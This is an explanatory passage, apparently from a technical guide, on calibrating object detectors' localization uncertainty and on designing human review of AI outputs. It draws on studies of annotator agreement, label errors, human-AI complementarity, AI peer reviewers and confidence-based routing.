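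Less precise training boxes do not always harm the detector. About 10% of the training boxes in Open Images came from a cheaper process in which people accepted or rejected boxes that a detector proposed. Annotators were told to accept a box if its IoU with a perfect one would exceed 0.7, and the accepted boxes had a mean IoU of 0.77 with hand-drawn ones. The dataset's makers trained one detector on accepted boxes and another on hand-drawn boxes for the same objects, and the two differed by less than 0.001 in average precision. That score was a variant of the PASCAL one, which traditionally requires an IoU of only 0.5, so the test could easily miss a small loss of accuracy in box placement.

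Disagreement between annotators limits what a test can measure. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) used 5,000 images from LVIS, a collection with 1,203 classes, that two sets of annotators had labelled independently. They scored one set of labels against the other as if it were a detector's output. They estimated that contradictory labels cap average precision at between 62.6 and 67.5, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The best detectors of 2024 were already near the top of that range. The contradictions included misplaced edges, wrong classes, missing or extra objects, and cases where one annotator merged what another had split, often because something hid the middle of an object.

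A detector's score can exceed the level of agreement between human annotators. Suppose two annotators scatter independently around the same centre, each with variance v. The squared distance between their answers averages 2v, but the squared distance from the centre to either answer averages only v. A detector that has learned the centre will therefore agree with each annotator better than they agree with each other. Further gains in score become hard to interpret once the detector reaches the level of human agreement.

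A dataset's makers can also measure whether people disagree about an object's existence or its edges. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, first match the boxes that different people drew around the same object, and count anyone assigned to the image who drew no matching box as voting "no object". They then compute Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha mostly reflects whether people found the same objects when the matching threshold is loose, and it reflects how precisely they placed the edges when the threshold is strict.

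### Errors in the reference labels

A detector can also appear wrong because the reference labels are inaccurate. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues relabelled their KITTI images, they added missing cars and tightened existing boxes. A reviewer scored against the original labels would have lost marks for correcting a loose box.

In the much larger re-annotation by Penquitt and colleagues, annotators marked every possible object with a point, drew boxes around the points, and then voted on the classes. Experts then searched samples of the images for objects that were still missing. On KITTI, they found that the original labels had missed 41.5% of all visible objects, including those in the deliberately unlabelled areas, and that the new labels missed 11.6%.

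The new labels substantially changed detectors' measured quality. RT-DETR, trained on KITTI's original labels, had an average precision of 78.5 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. It had presumably learned which objects KITTI's annotators tended to leave out. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its apparent false alarms were real objects missing from KITTI's original labels. On COCO, the changes were smaller and the detectors' ranking stayed largely the same.

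Penquitt and colleagues also tested three published methods for finding label errors automatically. All three did worse than ranking the detections that matched no label by the detector's confidence. This ranking works because most of the errors are missing boxes, and a confident detection where no label exists is good evidence of a missing box. It helps much less with boxes that are present but badly placed. The new labels do not record uncertainty about position, because that would have required several independent boxes for every object.

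### How a detector estimates its own position error

A detector can learn to estimate its position error from ordinary training data with one label per object. For each coordinate of a box, it outputs a predicted position μ and also a variance v. If y is the position in the label, the training penalty is

L = (y − μ)² / (2v) + ½ log v

A larger variance v reduces the penalty for a given error but increases the logarithmic term, so the detector cannot lower its total loss by declaring every edge uncertain. The loss is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal used it in 2017 to estimate depth and segment scenes. Yihui He and colleagues, and Kraus and Dietmayer, were among those who adapted it to bounding boxes.

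To find the best v, take all the edges that look alike to the detector and let E be their expected squared error. The average penalty is E/(2v) + ½ log v, and its derivative with respect to v is

−E/(2v²) + 1/(2v) = (v − E)/(2v²)

The derivative of the penalty with respect to v is negative when v is smaller than E and positive when v is larger, so the penalty is lowest when the predicted variance v equals the expected squared error E. Suppose the detector's typical error on half-hidden edges is 10 pixels, so that E = 100. The average penalty is 50 for v = 1, 2.8 for v = 100, and 4.6 for v = 10,000. Overconfidence therefore increases the penalty much more than excessive caution does. The detector learns the spread from many similar cases, so individual labels don't need uncertainty estimates.

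The expected squared error has two sources:

E = Var(y) + (μ − mean of y)²

The variance a detector should predict is the variance of the labels, which reflects ambiguity, plus the squared difference between the predicted position and the average label, which reflects the detector's error. The labels from the five annotators above have a mean of 425 and a variance of 110, so a detector that places the edge at 425 should predict a variance of 110, and one that places it at 435 should predict 110 + 10² = 210. Researchers call this predicted variance aleatoric uncertainty, but it measures ambiguity alone only if the detector has learned the average label.

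The variance also changes how the detector learns positions. Each label pulls the predicted coordinate in proportion to (y − μ)/v, so edges with a high variance influence training less. He and colleagues found that this variance-weighted loss alone raised the average precision of one detector on COCO from 23.6 to 26.4. A variance close to zero makes the pull extremely strong, so He and colleagues had the detector predict log v instead of v, and Kraus and Dietmayer trained for 125,000 steps without the variance before adding it. The extra computation is small. In *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2023), the variance outputs added 0.06% to the size of the detector.

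One more step is necessary before the variance means anything in pixels. Many detectors start from preset reference boxes and predict how to adjust them. To get the width, they multiply the width of the reference box by the exponential of the output. If that output has mean μ and variance v, the expected width is

reference width × exp(μ + v/2)

and its standard deviation is the expected width times √(exp(v) − 1). For a reference box 100 pixels wide with μ = 0 and v = 0.04, the expected width is 102 pixels and the standard deviation about 21. Earlier work had drawn random samples and converted each one. In the 2023 experiments, the exact formula was up to five times faster than accurate sampling.

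### Calibrating the estimate

Training does not necessarily reach the best possible variance, which the derivation gives. If errors follow a normal distribution and the predicted variances are right, about 68% of the true positions should lie within one standard deviation (√v) of the prediction. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found that 99% did on both KITTI and BDD100K, another collection of driving scenes, so the predicted variances were much too large. They suggest that training on several penalties at once and an uneven mix of data may be responsible.

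They corrected the uncertainty estimates with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. The method uses labelled images that the detector was not trained on and pairs each predicted uncertainty with the actual error. For example, if predicted uncertainties of 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels have errors of 1, 3, 2 and 5 pixels, the error falls from 3 to 2 as the predicted uncertainty rises. The method replaces both with their average, so the corrected values are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 5. Later predictions of 16 pixels are then corrected to 5.

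Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each combination of class and coordinate, or 28 curves for KITTI's seven classes, because detectors place some classes better than others. They also divided horizontal errors by box width and vertical errors by box height, so a horizontal error of 5 pixels counts as 2.5% on a box 200 pixels wide and 12.5% on one 40 pixels wide. This matches IoU, which for a shifted box depends only on d/s. Dividing by box size reduced the remaining calibration error on small objects a further sixfold compared with calibration in pixels.

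| Calibration on KITTI | Calibration error | Typical gap between predicted and actual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.384 | 13.0 |
| All uncertainties multiplied by one constant | 0.047 | 4.6 |
| One curve, in pixels | 0.032 | 4.5 |
| Separate curves, relative to box size | 0.025 | 4.4 |

The calibration error is the average gap between how often true positions should fall within a predicted range and how often they do. Multiplying every predicted uncertainty by one well-chosen constant achieved most of the improvement. This method is reasonable for a team with few labelled images, since isotonic regression can overfit and some of the 28 curves may rest on very few examples. The results for separate curves are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the curve by each object's true class, while a working pipeline has only the predicted class.

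Multiplying all of a detector's predicted variances by a constant, or adjusting them with a single rising curve, leaves the ranking of boxes unchanged, except for ties. Using separate curves or dividing by box size can change the ranking. This matters because, as Kraus and Dietmayer observed, the uncalibrated variance could be lower for a half-hidden pedestrian than for a fully visible one if the two predictions started from reference boxes of different sizes.

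In 2026, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues used the 2023 method with little change. They calibrated by class and coordinate, divided by box size and then averaged the four values into one number per box. Averaging discards some information, since a box with one very uncertain edge can get the same number as a box with four slightly uncertain ones. They added a test of whether showing the number to reviewers helps them, and a careful set of labels to judge the results by. They also warned that calibration tends to be worst on unusual images, where uncertainty is highest, and needs checking each time the detector is retrained.

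### What the variance tracks

If the variance captures ambiguity, it should rise when something hides part of the object. Kraus and Dietmayer tested this on EuroCity Persons by comparing the variance with four levels of occlusion, from fully visible to more than 80% hidden, separately for nine sizes of reference box. For the width, the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.50 for seven of the sizes and close to zero for the other two. For the height, it reached 0.45. They also estimated the uncertainty that comes from having too little training data by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much its predictions changed. This uncertainty showed no correlation with occlusion, which suggests that more photographs of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

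The 2023 experiments found the same link on driving scenes. On BDD100K, visible objects had 34% lower average uncertainty than hidden ones before calibration and 40% lower after. These figures exclude traffic lights and signs. Most of those were fully visible but had about twice the uncertainty of other classes, so occlusion is evidently not the only thing that makes an edge hard to place.

Uncertainty was also higher for small objects and where image quality was poor, as measured by BRISQUE, an automatic score computed here on the image area around each box. Part of the link with size arises because dividing the uncertainty by the box's width and height gives smaller boxes higher values, but this is the part that matters for IoU.

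The evidence on whether the variance predicts badly placed boxes is more mixed. Earlier studies of detectors that use laser scans instead of photographs found no correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and IoU. Kraus and Dietmayer found that uncertainty fell once the IoU passed 0.7, except that the variance of the vertical position first rose at around 0.8. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found in 2023 that boxes below an IoU threshold had a higher average uncertainty than boxes above it, whichever threshold they chose. Two groups with different averages can still overlap heavily, so a designer who wants to use the variance to pick out individual boxes should measure its AUROC on the pipeline's own data.

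### Which ambiguities a person can resolve

A high variance may have any of three causes, and only one of them is a reason to send the box to a person.

Some edges are unclear to the detector but clear to a person who looks more closely. The detector in the 2026 experiment worked on images scaled to 1,024 by 512 pixels, whereas participants could zoom in. People can also use context, such as by judging a car's length from the distance between its wheels. A reviewer can therefore sometimes correct a box even when more training data would not remove the detector's uncertainty, because the reviewer may have more information or make better use of it.

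Other edges are unclear because there is no agreed rule for what the box should contain. Annotators may not know whether to include the hidden part of a car, or whether five overlapping bicycles need five boxes or one. Large datasets use different rules. Open Images allows a single box for more than five heavily overlapping objects of the same class, while COCO's annotators outlined 10 to 15 objects individually before grouping the rest. *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (Prokhorov and Kalinin, 2026) compares two sets of labels for the same collection of acne photographs. One has 18,983 boxes on 1,457 images, or 13 per image. The other has 32,443 boxes on 1,204 images, or 27 per image. It leaves out low-quality images, and the experts who labeled it had instructions to mark more lesions.

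Without a rule for placing boxes in ambiguous cases, reviewers apply their own preferences. Strafforello and colleagues showed people boxes shifted to an IoU of exactly 0.5. For objects with a distinct front and back, people accepted boxes that covered the front more often than boxes with the same IoU that covered the back. Sending such cases to more reviewers only adds more personal preferences to the labels. The remedy is to write down one rule, apply it to the existing labels as well, and retrain the detector.

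Finally, some edges are impossible to place, such as the hidden end of a car of unknown length behind a van. A reviewer would also be guessing, and the guess may do harm because the next detector will learn from it as though it were a measured position. It is better to keep the detector's estimate and its uncertainty, or to mark the edge as hidden.

The variance cannot separate these cases, because all of them produce a large expected squared error. A small test can separate them by having several people independently place a sample of high-variance edges on the bare image, with zoom and the same context as a reviewer. For example, a detector with a standard deviation of 15 pixels has an expected squared error of 225. If the people's answers have a variance of 5, they can see something that the detector misses, and review should remove most of the error. If the answers form two clusters,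 at 400 and 460, the labelling rule needs to be clarified. If they scatter evenly with a variance of 110, the average squared difference between two people's answers will be 220, so a reviewer's line would match a colleague's only about as well as the detector's does.

People can agree on a box and still be wrong, since they may share a habit such as drawing boxes too large. If the images come from video and a van hides the end of a car, a later frame in which the van has moved can show where the car ended.

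## Choosing the form of collaboration

Once a test has shown that people can correct some of a detector's errors, the designer has to decide how the reviewer and the detector will work together. The reviewer might judge some images alone, place one edge of each box, or check everything the detector produces. The best arrangement depends on why the person and the model give different answers.

### Differences in information and in capability

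Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace such differences to two sources. Information asymmetry is a difference in the information the person and the model have about a case. A radiologist may have talked to the patient, while a model that reads X-rays has only the image. The model can also have more information, as when a driver-assistance system has laser measurements that the driver lacks. Capability asymmetry is a difference in what they can do with the same information. In a distorted photograph, a person may recognise a dog that the model misses, while the model may detect small pixel variations that the person overlooks.

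Hemmer and colleagues ran an experiment on each. To study information, they asked 101 people to estimate the listing prices of 15 houses. The participants and the model had each house's street, city, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half of the participants also saw a photograph of the house, which the model did not have. Each person made an estimate, saw the model's, and then gave a final one.

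| Average error in dollars | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 251,282 | 200,510 |
| Model alone | 163,080 | 163,080 |
| Person after seeing the model's estimate | 160,095 | 148,009 |

Without the photograph, the final estimates were not statistically significantly better than the model's. With the photograph, their average error was 9% lower than the model's. People who had the photograph but worked alone were still much less accurate than the model, so the less accurate party can improve the result if it has information the other lacks.

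In the experiment on capability, 144 people classified 15 distorted photographs of things such as airplanes, dogs and cars, with advice from one of two models. Each model misclassified 4 of the 15. The researchers had trained one in the usual way and the other, the complementary model, partly on people's answers, so that it would learn to classify the images people find hard. People misclassified about 30% of the images without advice, 24.7% with the ordinary model's advice and 14.6% with the complementary model's.

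The researchers chose the 15 images so that the two models would be equally accurate on them but make different errors. On the full test set, the complementary model was wrong on 33.8% of images and the ordinary one on 26.7%. The experiment therefore shows how much people can gain from a model whose errors differ from theirs, but not whether this kind of training is worthwhile overall. Byun and Wilder tried to make models' errors differ from people's through prompting, which mostly failed, and they also suspect that the change has to be made earlier, during training.

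Knowing which asymmetry is present helps a designer, because removing a difference in information sometimes costs less than hiring reviewers. If people place edges better only because they can zoom in, the designer could first try giving the detector larger images.

### Five ways to divide the work

**Full automation** uses all of the model's answers without human review. It suits tasks where people rarely correct the model's errors, or where the corrections aren't worth the effort. Legal or safety requirements may still call for a human reviewer.

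**Handing over whole items** means either the model or a person answers each item. This works when the person does better on a recognisable kind of item. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) analyses tasks with two kinds of case and shows that complementarity is possible when the gap between the person's error and the model's differs enough from one kind to the other. This can happen even when both find the same kind harder. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of visible cars and 30% of hidden ones, and a person is wrong on 4% and 15%. If half the cars are hidden, the model is wrong on 16% overall and the person on 9.5%, but giving only the hidden cars to the person lowers the error to 8.5%.

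**Splitting one item** gives the person and the model different parts of it. A detector could label a car and mark its three visible edges, leaving the reviewer to mark the hidden one. This suits tasks where the person and the model are each better at different parts of nearly every item.

Whether the human and the AI should both judge every item depends partly on how much information they share. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) reports simulations in which a "human" and a "machine" each learned to predict an outcome from some of its features. As they shared more features, the gain from combining them on the same item fell, and the gain from choosing between them item by item rose. When the two have mostly different information, assigning an item to only one of them leaves out the information available only to the other.

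In **independent double judgement**, the human and the AI each judge every item without seeing the other's answer, and a fixed rule combines the results. This requires a full human judgement per item and suits pairs that rarely make the same errors. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and raises a flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both examine the patient and raise a flag, the chance is 83.1%, provided that their errors are independent. But requiring two flags would detect only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, while requiring just one would detect 91% and wrongly flag about 2% of healthy people.

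When **a person decides last**, they see the model's answer before giving the final one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found this in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). This arrangement works only if the person can recognise the model's mistakes.

### The condition for a gain when a person decides last

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out how well the person has to recognise those mistakes. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a lesion. The person answers, sees the model's answer and then gives a final answer. Cases on which the model and the final answer are both right add equally to both accuracies, so the difference between the accuracies is

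Pr(final right) − Pr(model right) = Pr(final right, model wrong) − Pr(final wrong, model right)

Now suppose that whenever the person and the model agree at first, the final answer is the one they agree on. If the final answer is right and the model wrong, they must have disagreed, so the person was right and overruled the model. If the final answer is wrong and the model right, the person was wrong and overruled the model. Therefore

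gain over the model = C − W

Here C is the share of all cases on which the person rightly overrules the model, and W is the share on which the person wrongly overrules it.

Complementarity also requires the final answers to be more accurate than the person's first answers. By the same argument, this happens when the person switches from a wrong answer to the model's correct one more often than from a correct answer to the model's wrong one. If the model is more accurate than the person, the final answers only need to be more accurate than the model's.

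People do sometimes abandon an answer on which they and the model agreed. Let D₊ be the share of cases on which both were wrong and the final answer was right, and D₋ the share on which both were right and the final answer was wrong. The full formula is

gain over the model = C − W + D₊ − D₋

Campagner and colleagues applied this analysis to seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, received advice from a real or simulated model and then gave a final diagnosis. The table shows their counts for radiologists judging knee MRI scans and endoscopists judging videos of colorectal lesions.

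| | Knee MRI | Colorectal videos |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Rightly overruled the model | 202 | 954 |
| Wrongly overruled the model | 238 | 251 |
| Rightly gave way to the model | 46 | 827 |
| Wrongly gave way to the model | 21 | 540 |
| Both wrong at first, final answer right | 1 | 245 |
| Both right at first, final answer wrong | 11 | 173 |
| Accuracy of clinicians alone | 76.3% | 76.9% |
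| Accuracy of the model alone | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 77.3% | 80.2% |

For the MRI scans, overruling the model added 202 right answers and lost 238, a net loss of 36. Departing from a shared answer added 1 and lost 11, a net loss of 10. The total is 46 fewer right answers than the model gave, or 3.0 percentage points, which matches the difference between the two accuracies.

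For the colorectal videos, overruling produced 954 − 251 = 703 extra right answers, and the correction adds 245 − 173 = 72. The total of 775 is a gain of 7.3 points over the model. But these endoscopists were already better than the model, so complementarity depends on the comparison with their own first answers. The gain over those answers is 827 − 540 + 72 = 359 right answers, or 3.4 points.

### The dominance trap

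In four of the seven studies, the final answers were less accurate than the model's. In all four, the model was more accurate than the clinicians, who were wrong more often than right when they overruled it. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap", in which a strong model can prevent complementarity if people fail to identify the cases it gets wrong. They suggest that people come to rely on such a model and stop correcting it.

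Their counts suggest that clinicians instead lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice. The radiologists initially disagreed with the model on 507 MRI judgements and kept their own answer on 440 of them, or 87%. In the other three studies with a loss of accuracy, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 74% of disagreements.

A short calculation shows why this costs more as the model improves. Let Ω again be the opportunity (only the person is right) and R the risk (only the model is right). Suppose the person keeps their own answer in a fraction k of disagreements but cannot tell which of those answers are right. Then C = kΩ and W = kR, so

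gain over the model = k(Ω − R)

The difference Ω − R equals the person's accuracy minus the model's, so if the model is more accurate, any k above zero produces a loss. To produce a gain, the person has to keep right answers more than R/Ω times as often as wrong ones.

The radiologists kept 91% of their right answers and 84% of their wrong ones, a ratio of 1.08, but they needed more than 1.27. The endoscopists kept 64% of their right answers and 23% of their wrong ones, a ratio of 2.7, and they needed only 0.72 to beat the weaker model. A more accurate model usually leaves a smaller opportunity and a larger risk, which raises the ratio its reviewers must reach.

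The seven studies differed in their tasks, clinicians and models, so they cannot show that a stronger model by itself causes the loss. A designer can still calculate the two rates from a pilot in which reviewers record an answer before they see the model's. If reviewers keep their own right and wrong answers about equally often, asking them to overrule the model less will reduce the loss, but it can become a gain only if they get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

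### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger body of research, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, a model alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

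| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where people were better than the model | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the model was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

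On average, people did better with a model's help than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than either alone when people outperformed the model, and worse than the model alone when the model outperformed people. One of the experiments found both results, using the same interface for two tasks and a model that was right 73% of the time on each. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the model, which was still below the model's own accuracy. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model.

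Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. Habit may also contribute, since people who mostly keep their own answers lose a lot when the model is more accurate than they are, and little otherwise.

The difference in gain between creating content and choosing among options was statistically significant, but the gain for creating content was not, because only 34 results covered it. The researchers think creative tasks combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that a model can fill in, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the model each made the whole decision. Reviewing boxes falls between these categories, because accepting or rejecting a box is a choice between fixed options but redrawing one is not. Neither average is therefore a good forecast for an annotation pipeline.

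Results also varied widely around the averages. In the comparison with the better party, about 98% of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The experiments are old by the standards of the field. Where models have since surpassed people, the row with the largest loss is the most relevant to a pipeline in which a person makes the final decision.

### How shared information limits the gain

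Amin and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why a gain might appear and then vanish as AI models improve. In their model, a person estimates an unknown number, such as the position of a hidden edge. The person and the AI each have some of the many independent clues to it, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

Precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error, measures the strength of evidence. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows in advance, h the precision of the person's clues, and a the precision of the AI's clues. The expected squared error is 1/(p + h) for the person alone and 1/(p + a) for the AI alone.

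A person who combined the evidence perfectly could only gain from the AI's estimate. Amin and colleagues instead assume correlation neglect, a mistake that psychologists have observed in experiments: the person treats the AI's estimate as fully independent evidence and so counts the shared clues twice. The expected squared error is then

L = 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

The term 1/T is the error if the two had no clues in common, and the other term is the penalty for overlap. The person does better with the AI than without it when L is below 1/(p + h). Multiplying out, this condition becomes

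a > (2λ − 1)(p + h)

If the AI shares less than half of its clues with the person, the right-hand side is negative and any AI helps. If it shares more than half, a weak AI does harm, because the person learns little and counts much of the evidence twice. There is also an upper limit on the AI's strength, above which the person's double counting makes the combined estimate worse than the AI's alone. The table gives both limits for p = h = 1, where an AI with a = 1 is as capable as the person.

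| Overlap λ | AI capability a at which the two together beat either alone |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 to 2.56 |
| 0.50 | 0 to 1.41 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 to 1.21 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 to 1.06 |
| 0.75 or more | none |

Complementarity therefore has both a lower and an upper limit only at intermediate overlap, here between 0.5 and 0.75. The range between the lower and upper limits narrows as overlap grows and disappears when λ reaches ½ + h/(2(p + h)).

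Amin and colleagues also argue that better models of the same kind will not reduce the overlap between the model's clues and the reviewer's. If each generation draws more clues at random from the same pool, the reviewer will already know about the same share of them. As capability rises, full automation becomes the best choice. Reviewers could delay this by learning to discount shared evidence, and designers could delay it by giving reviewers information from outside the pool, such as a second camera view.

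These limits are hard to apply directly because the researchers leave measuring overlap in real tasks to future work. The limits also assume that the person knows how reliable each source is and makes no mistake except double counting. The radiologists in the MRI study made a different mistake by giving the model's advice too little weight. The theory is most useful as a warning that a reviewer who looks at the same image as a strong detector, with no other information, may add little.

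### Splitting by kind of judgement: peer review

Scientific peer review is a good test of splitting the work on one item between humans and AI, because judging a paper involves separate questions about novelty, evidence and clarity. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which also had access to supplementary files and code where authors had submitted them.

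The scientists judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the AI reviewers. But they rated the AI reviewers' correct criticisms as more significant. On average, 60% of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were correct, significant and well supported, against 48% for the best human reviewer. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper and the human reviewers had no limit, which may have raised the AI reviewers' average.

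Human and AI reviewers concentrated on much the same parts of a paper but found different faults. A single AI reviewer commented on the part of the paper at issue for 64% of a human reviewer's criticisms, compared with 44% for a second human. Yet the AI reviewer made the same criticism in only 27% of cases, and the second human in 26%. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts that a human had criticised but only 46% of the criticisms. No human had raised 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct.

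Criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI would therefore keep most of the variety in a panel's criticisms, but replacing all of them would not.

The weaknesses Kim and colleagues found in AI reviewers suggest which tasks to leave to people. The AI reviewers often misunderstood the conventions of a research subfield, lost track of material spread over several files and exaggerated minor problems. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 emphasised a paper's broader implications and gave too little weight to its novelty. In the 2026 paper's own tests, the best system caught 71.6% of the errors planted in mathematics, claims, reasoning and experimental design, and six models together caught 83.3%.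 A journal could therefore use several models to search for such errors and ask people to concentrate on novelty and the standards of the field.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, replace such rules of thumb with a calculation. They divide a review into ten aspects, including originality, clarity and the rigour of the evidence. A language model scores all ten, a person scores a few, and a statistical model predicts the paper's average reviewer score from both. In the simplest version, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

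value = β² × (variance of the human score that the AI's scores do not explain)

Here β measures how strongly that unexplained part predicts the overall score. Suppose aspect A has β = 2 and an unexplained standard deviation of 0.1, while aspect B has β = 1 and an unexplained standard deviation of 0.3. Their values are 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 and 1 × 0.09 = 0.09, so the person should score B even though A has more influence on the result.

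The size of the disagreement between a person and the AI is a poor guide to which aspects a person should score. If the AI scores every paper exactly 0.2 too high on clarity, the statistical model can subtract 0.2, and a human score adds nothing. If the AI gives every paper the same score for originality while people's scores vary widely, a human score adds a lot. The full formula also accounts for overlap between aspects when several are chosen at once.

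Tan and colleagues tested the method on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. When people scored only three of the ten aspects, the average prediction error was within 0.013 points of the error when they scored all ten. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by how much people and the AI disagreed, worked substantially worse. The best three aspects were the same for every paper, so an editor could choose them in advance.

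The result is probably optimistic, because the aspect scores come from written reviews that also reflect the overall score the method has to predict. Nobody had asked reviewers to score the ten aspects, so the researchers used a language model to extract the scores from the reviews. The principle can also apply to object detection, where the parts are the class and the four edges of the box. A reviewer's time is best spent on an edge that the detector places unreliably, that people can place well, and that matters for how the box will be used.

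### Tuning the detector to its reviewer

A designer can also adjust the detector to suit the person who checks its output. Lowering the minimum confidence for drawing a box reduces missed objects but adds false alarms. The setting that works best for the detector alone may not give the best results after review.

Suppose a set of images contains 1,000 objects. At a low threshold, the detector misses 50 of them and raises 400 false alarms, while at a high threshold it misses 150 and raises 40. One reviewer removes 95% of the false alarms but finds only 30% of the objects the detector missed. Another searches the images more carefully and finds 80% of the missed objects, but removes only 60% of the false alarms.

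| Errors left after review | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who is good at rejecting boxes | 35 missed + 20 false = 55 | 105 missed + 2 false = 107 |
| Reviewer who is good at searching | 10 missed + 160 false = 170 | 30 missed + 16 false = 46 |

The low threshold is better for the reviewer who rejects boxes well, while the high threshold is better for the one who searches well. The choice also depends on how much harm each type of error does. If a missed object is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the weighted error totals for the reviewer who searches well are 260 at the low threshold and 316 at the high one, so the low threshold becomes better for both reviewers.

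The paid workers in the 2015 image-labelling experiments were much better at rejecting badly fitting boxes than at telling whether an object still lacked a box. For reviewers like these, a detector that draws too many boxes is usually safer than one that draws too few.

More boxes also take longer to check. In the example, the low threshold produces 1,350 boxes and the high one 890. Extra false alarms can make a reviewer impatient. When Nguyen and colleagues opened a paper-reviewing system to the public, users' most common complaints about its comments concerned false alarms and trivial points. A designer should therefore measure both of the reviewer's correction rates at several thresholds, since a reviewer who removes 95% of 40 false alarms may remove a smaller share of 400.

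## Choosing which predictions go to a person

Whatever threshold a designer sets for drawing boxes, the detector usually produces more of them than people have time to check, so a routing rule has to pick the ones they see. How much routing helps depends on how many items go to people and how much better people are than the model on those items:

gain over the model = share routed × (human accuracy − model accuracy on the routed items)

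The formula leaves out the items the model keeps, because their answers do not change. People can be worse than the model overall and still improve the result, as long as they are better on the items they receive.

### The accounting rule in a fact-checking pipeline

Jain and colleagues provide figures for a worked example. Their test used 1,918 sentences, each with a trusted label of "accurate" or "inaccurate". They hired 475 people through Prolific, requiring no fact-checking skill, to research the sentences online without the model's help. Each sentence received 5.5 judgements on average. Raters could also choose finer labels such as "disputed", which the researchers counted as "inaccurate". The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as an error.

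Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for their majority vote. People decided the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence, its agreement with itself over repeated answers, was 0.62 or lower. That is 14.6% of the total. On those sentences the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%, so

gain = 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

Routing some sentences to people raised accuracy from the model's 87.7% to 89.3%. Sending every sentence to people would have lowered it by 7.1 points. Jain and colleagues say routing worked because the confidence score was fairly well calibrated and because people's accuracy fell less than the model's on the sentences where the model was unsure.

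The gain depended on having several people judge each sentence. If a single rater is also 5.5 points worse than the vote on the routed sentences, the gain shrinks to about 0.8 points. Raters judged about 25 sentences an hour, so the routed sentences took roughly 61 hours of work. That work produced about 30 more correct answers, or one for every two hours.

### From thresholds to learned rules

A confidence threshold sends every item below a certain score to a person. If the score is calibrated, the best threshold is where the model's confidence equals people's accuracy on items with that score. For example, if people are right on 72% of items near a confidence of 0.72, they should review the items below it, provided they are more accurate than the model there. Jain and colleagues found a range of thresholds below 0.74 that beat the model alone. They picked 0.62 because it was among the best,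 but they measured the gain on the same sentences they used to pick it, so the result is somewhat optimistic. A designer should choose the threshold on one sample and measure the gain on another.

In object detection, a threshold meant to catch misplaced boxes has to apply to localization uncertainty instead of class confidence.

**Comparing confidence** means asking the person to rate their confidence too and keeping the answer with the higher calibrated score. This can avoid replacing the model's guess with a worse one when both are unsure. But the person has to judge each item before the comparison, so the rule alone saves no labour. Xu and colleagues tested a version that saves labour by having people judge only the items where the model's confidence is below a threshold. The person's answer replaces the model's only if the person's confidence is at least as high.

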